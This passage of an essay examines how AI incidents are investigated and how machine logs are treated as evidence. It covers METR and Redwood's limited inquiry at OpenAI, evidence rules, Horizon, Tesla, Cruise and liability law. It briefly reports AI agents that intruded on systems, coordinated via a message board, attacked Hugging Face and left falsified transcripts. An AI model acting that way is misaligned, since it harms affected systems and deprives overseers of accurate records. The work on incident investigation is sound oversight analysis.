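OpenAI also used its right to redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues had included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in a private version of the report, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acceptable description of it. They stated that OpenAI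 had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

This disclosure makes the redactions much less troubling, because someone who has seen the redacted material has said publicly how much it matters.

The time limit harmed the investigation more. OpenAI first offered the investigators two days, beginning on 29 July, and supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators questioned how it had assembled the data, OpenAI invited them back on 5 August and again on 15 August, when it added 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. Some of these overlapped with the first set.

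The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. Ajeya Cotra told The Indian Express that their view of the incident had changed "in big ways" over the six days. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have received a less accurate report, and nobody outside the company could have known.

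### Was it independent?

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, told The Indian Express that it covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. OpenAI's report describes that compromise, but no outsider has checked the description.

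Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the idea that AI companies need unusual secrecy. She argued that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property, so they could get it at AI companies too. This is a good argument against the limit on excerpts, but a weaker one against restricting the details they include about working attacks, which could help other intruders.

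In an unusually frank footnote, METR's investigators write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that these considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI's feedback on structure, emphasis and tone also led to some changes. But the investigators stand by their substantive claims about the questions in scope, and say that OpenAI was forthcoming and sets a strong precedent.

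The report contains several findings that OpenAI would hardly have chosen to publicise, including the falsified transcripts. So the investigators probably drew their own conclusions from the records, but they weren't independent in choosing which records to examine or for how long, and Shlegeris's criticism applies to that choice. A company that wanted a favourable report could get one from honest investigators by steering them towards the less damaging parts of an incident.

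METR had asked for a broader investigation than the one it got at OpenAI. Its proposal for root-cause investigations, which The Decoder summarises, would let outside researchers run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper study, they would retrain a model without part of that data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Narrower ones, like the one at OpenAI, would come first to establish the basic facts.

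### The powers of an accident investigator

Aviation investigators don't depend on an invitation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents under a federal statute:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | The NTSB after an aircraft accident |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI | The Board |
| Records | Data that OpenAI assembled, on request | The Board can inspect records and issue subpoenas |
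| Preservation | Up to OpenAI | The operator must preserve wreckage, recorders and related records until the Board takes custody or releases them |
| Witnesses | Staff who agreed to talk | The Board can compel testimony |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The Board publishes its own report, within legal limits on confidential material |

The preservation duty would probably make the largest difference for AI agents. It begins with the accident, covers related records as well as the machine, and lasts until the investigator releases them. Article 73 of the AI Act contains part of this duty, but only for high-risk systems.

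An investigator with legal powers would still need the company's help. The NTSB routinely brings in the aircraft's manufacturer and the airline as parties to an investigation because they understand the equipment best, but the Board leads and can remove a party that breaks its rules. Someone investigating an AI system with similar powers would also need OpenAI's engineers to explain how a data set was put together, but could demand the complete set if the explanation was unsatisfactory.

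Mandatory access also raises a concern similar to METR's about discouraging disclosure, because a developer that expects a subpoena may write less down. Aviation reduces this problem by separating safety investigations from blame. The Board can't impose fines, and federal law keeps its conclusions about an accident's cause out of civil suits for damages, so anyone who wants compensation has to prove the case from the underlying records.

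## Machine records in court

Suppose the refund company sues the vendor that sold it the faulty harness in US federal court. Before a jury can see the log, the company has to authenticate it, which means producing enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the file is what the company claims it is. The company can meet this low standard under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence by having an engineer describe how the harness writes its log and show that the process produces an accurate result.

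### Getting a log admitted

Since December 2017, parties have been able to submit a written certificate instead of calling an engineer to testify. A qualified person can certify under Rule 902(13) that an electronic system produces an accurate result, or under Rule 902(14) that a copy of data is faithful, usually after checking that the original and the copy have the same hash. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

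The hash can reveal only changes made after the data was copied, so it can't show that an administrator changed 4,000 to 400 the day before. A hash chain with an outside witness could reveal that change, but the rule doesn't require one. An engineer could also sign a Rule 902(13) certificate in good faith for a harness that drops decimal points, because nobody has to test the software first.

The rules make it easy to confuse a genuine record with a correct one. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a memo to the federal rules committee about the criticism that Rule 901(b)(9) conflates authentication with reliability. According to the memo, abolishing the rule could have unintended effects on simpler machine records.

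The hearsay rule is a separate obstacle. It excludes many statements made outside the courtroom because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. American courts generally don't apply it to entries that a machine generates by itself, such as the time of a payment. It is less clear whether the rule applies to the entry "approved_by=staff-22", since that entry reports a person's decision. The company would probably rely on the exception for routine business records, but an opponent can defeat that argument by showing that the record is untrustworthy.

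### When the log no longer exists

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic data. It applies only if a party should have preserved the data for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the missing data. The judge may presume that the data was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data, and not just that it was grossly careless.

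In the refund case, if the gateway overwrote its log after two weeks and the bookkeeper noticed the error after three, the company would face no sanction, because it had no reason to expect a lawsuit when the log disappeared. If the company's lawyer wrote to the vendor on Friday and a routine deletion removed the transcript on Sunday, the judge could order measures to make up for the loss. If a manager read the transcript and then deleted it, the company could lose the case. But if the model provider still had a copy, Rule 37(e) might not apply.

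The rule also doesn't cover records that a company never made, such as a copy of what its approval screen displayed.

### Proposed Rule 707

These rules assume that a machine record reports an event. An AI system can also give an opinion about events, as the AI reviewers did when they classified the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A human expert giving that opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods. If a technician simply prints out the AI's opinion, it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies.

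*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reproduces an abstract by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. Bellin thinks American evidence rules can mostly cope with AI, but that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He looks to hearsay law to fill that gap. The federal committee that drafts evidence rules takes a different view. Its chair, Furman (2026), wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

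The committee proposed a new Rule 707 instead, which would apply Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The committee took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026. The American Association for Justice objected that the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford the necessary experts. The Justice Department also opposed the rule, arguing that it would serve little purpose because existing rules already apply, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported.

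On 7 May 2026, the committee declined to advance the rule and revised it for further study. The new draft covers the products of "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, and commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests.

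The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That definition seems broad enough to include a spam filter. At a committee meeting on 15 October, invited speakers struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

Rule 707 is therefore still a draft. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. That may have been optimistic, since by 3 November *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

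Even if the rule passed, it would cover little of the refund log, because entries like "amount=4000.00" are not the kind of opinion an expert gives. The worst known failure of machine evidence involved ordinary figures like these.

### Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office, the state-owned company behind Britain's post office branches, introduced an accounting system called Horizon, which Fujitsu built and ran. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. The Post Office also brought its own prosecutions against hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

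Many of the shortfalls existed only in Horizon. In *Bates v Post Office*, a civil claim by about 550 subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser examined the system in detail and ruled in December 2019 that its original version was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls on numerous occasions. He found the version introduced in 2010 only slightly better.

He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version of the system, they could make an insertion look like the subpostmaster's own work. The Post Office had denied for years that such remote changes were possible. This denial allowed a prosecutor to tell a jury that only the subpostmaster and her staff had access to the accounts.

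Fujitsu kept a protected archive of branch transactions, but if a bug created a false transaction, the archive preserved it along with the genuine ones. An expert could still have used the archive to look for faults, yet the Post Office brought many prosecutions without obtaining the relevant data. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions an affront to justice.

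Counts of the convictions vary. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 between 2000 and 2015. Flinders's *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* reports that the government introduced legislation in 2024 to overturn about 900. The larger figure includes cases brought by other prosecutors, such as the Crown Prosecution Service. More than 100 people had won individual appeals before Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions at once.

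### The presumption that computers work

English law helped the prosecutors because courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The subpostmasters couldn't see the bugs from their counters, and Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes rebutting the presumption as practically impossible for them. The Post Office knew about some of the bugs and didn't tell the defendants.

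Previously, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, courts could admit a computer record only if the prosecution showed that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement unnecessary. According to Bird & Bird's *Computer-Generated Evidence*, the Commission relied heavily on a law professor's 1991 remark that most computer error is either immediately detectable or results from wrong data entry. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, effective the following year. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change during the Commission's consultation.

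Bringing back section 69 would not be enough to prevent another Horizon. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly, without requiring a computer expert. Forensic investigators later found that Capture, an accounting program the Post Office used before Horizon, was reasonably likely to have caused shortfalls. Flinders describes the case of Patricia Owen, a Capture user convicted of stealing £6,000 in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. The Court of Appeal has yet to decide whether her conviction was safe, but if it was not, section 69 failed to protect her.

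Reform has moved slowly. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether prosecutors should have to prove that software works. It warned that a new rule would not deal with deliberate failures to disclose evidence, according to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025). On 11 February 2026, four members of the House of Lords proposed amending the Victims and Courts Bill to address computer evidence, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. Critics of reform say that computer evidence is too common for courts to examine every time. Baroness Kidron, one of the four, replied that such pervasive evidence should not be above the law.

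Later that month, a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. His statement was encouraging but did not commit the government to a particular rule or date. Keir Starmer's government, which had opened the consultation, left office later in 2026.

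A new rule would have to treat text messages differently from the output of a complicated accounting system. Otherwise, prosecutors would spend much of their time proving that phones were working properly. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in law enforcement, recommended shifting the burden of proof and matching scrutiny to the type of system. This seems the best available option. For an accounting system, it could mean disclosing the list of known errors and the names of everyone able to change the accounts.

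### The Tesla data that a hacker found

The subpostmasters faced records that existed and were wrong. In *Benavides v Tesla*, the argument was over whether the record existed at all.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the vehicle.

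The car had saved a "collision snapshot", a package of video and sensor data from around the time of the crash. When the plaintiffs asked for the snapshot, Tesla said it didn't have it. The plaintiffs' lawyers then hired a hacker who uses the name greentheonly to examine a copy of the memory in the car's Autopilot computer. He found that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla shortly after the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla used this information to find the snapshot on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

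The deletion in the car could be innocent, since clearing files that have already been sent frees up limited storage. Tesla's failure to find its own copy is harder to excuse, but it doesn't prove anyone lied. A large company can lose track of a file, especially if the employees who answer the lawyers' questions don't know the upload exists. Rule 37(e) would not have applied to the data because the plaintiffs recovered it, but a judge can punish late disclosure under other rules.

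In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assessed the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. It also asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026.

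The jury heard about much more than the missing data, including how Tesla had marketed Autopilot, so the verdict doesn't show how much, if at all, the missing data increased the damages. But the case shows the value of examining a device independently. If police had returned the computer to its owner and he had scrapped it, the plaintiffs might have had no way to contradict Tesla.

### What Cruise left out

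Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had the data on its 2023 San Francisco crash from the start. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which pulling over would have been more reasonable.

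Cruise employees knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but they didn't mention it. The company also left it out of its first written reports to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had meant to rely on a video of the crash to show regulators the dragging. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody told the regulators what they had missed.

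California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
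| US Justice Department | $500,000 | Submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

The Justice Department agreed not to pursue its criminal charge if Cruise met certain conditions for three years. The fines totalled about $2.1 million, which was small for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its driverless service in the state.

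The regulators needed the video file, and time to watch it, on the day they received Cruise's summary. Tamper-evident storage would not have helped them, because nobody altered the video.

### What vehicle recorders store

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when it detects a crash. If a manufacturer installs one, US rules require it to record certain data, including the car's speed, brake and accelerator use, seat belt status and the force of the impact. For years the rules required five seconds of data from before a crash, but an amendment adopted in 2024 extends this to 20 seconds for future vehicles. The data can show that a driver didn't brake, but not what she saw or whether software was steering.

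UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, requires a second recorder in cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver's constant attention. This recorder logs when the system turns on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation.

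This recorder is designed to show whether the driver or the system was in control. Its timestamps need only be accurate to within a second. When two entries share a timestamp, the recorder must still preserve their order, so a lawyer can tell whether the driver took over before the collision. Matching the entries to roadside camera footage is harder, since a car at 60 km/h travels about 17 metres in a second.

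Neither recorder has to store what the cameras saw or how the software interpreted it, so both would leave the main questions in the Tesla and Cruise cases open. The Tesla jury had to decide how much blame Autopilot deserved, and everybody already knew it was on. Nobody was in the Cruise car, so there was no driver to blame, and investigators needed the video and the software's classification of the impact.

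### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will give injured people a stronger claim to this kind of data. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software. The manufacturer's liability is strict, but the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

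The Directive helps with that proof in two stages. First, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. Second, if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, but it then has to find the evidence to do so.

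The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at its disposal", so a manufacturer that never recorded anything has nothing to disclose. Two other presumptions partly fill this gap. A court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the Directive's preamble, this includes a product that lacks the logging that EU or national law requires, which will matter for high-risk AI systems once their logging duties begin. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely.

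The refund company can't claim under the Directive, however recently it bought the harness. The Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The company's missing 3,600 is a purely financial loss, so the company would have to sue the vendor under their contract or national law. A customer who received 40 instead of 400 couldn't use the Directive either, because a shortfall of money isn't damage to property. But if a defect in a consumer's AI agent made it erase her family photographs, she could claim for the lost data and ask the court to order the manufacturer to hand over the agent's logs.

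### Three rules and a company's reasons to keep logs

Each of these legal systems makes good records more or less valuable to the company that keeps them:

| Rule | What it encourages | What it doesn't encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Presume that records are reliable | Keeping records the company can use against others | Looking for errors in them |
| Require proof of reliability | Testing the software and documenting its faults | Keeping records that only an opponent would use |
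| Presume fault when records are missing | Keeping complete records | Making sure the records are true |

Thimbleby, a computer scientist who wants the presumption of reliability changed, acknowledges that it saves time and avoids technical arguments. It does little harm for most routine records. But it gives a company like the Post Office a reason not to investigate its own system, because a written record of a bug would give a defendant the evidence needed to challenge figures that the court would otherwise accept.

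Requiring proof reverses this, because a company could not then rely on an untested log. The refund company would have a reason to keep old versions of its harness and to compare its totals with the payment service's every evening. How well the rule works depends on what courts accept as proof. Companies will offer nothing stronger than a store detective's word if that is enough, but if every log needs an expert, a small shop may give up a good claim for 3,600 because proving it costs more.

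To see the effect of the third rule, suppose a company faces claims of 100,000 each and is at fault in half of them. With a full log, the court always decides correctly. Without a log, the claimant wins 20% of the time if she has to prove fault, and 90% of the time if the court presumes it.

| | Average payment with a full log | Average payment without a log |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant has to prove fault | 50,000 | 20,000 |
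| Court presumes fault when the log is missing | 50,000 | 90,000 |

Under the ordinary rule, the company saves 30,000 per claim by keeping no log, whereas under the presumption it saves 40,000 by keeping one. It would therefore be willing to spend up to that amount on good logging.

The presumption works less well after an accident, when the company can read the log. In this example, if the log shows that the company was at fault, producing it costs the company 100,000 and deleting it costs 90,000 on average. The company saves 10,000 by deleting it, so the law also needs a separate penalty for deliberate destruction. If courts catch half of the deletions, that penalty has to exceed 20,000.

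A company could also avoid the presumption altogether by producing a complete log with a false entry.
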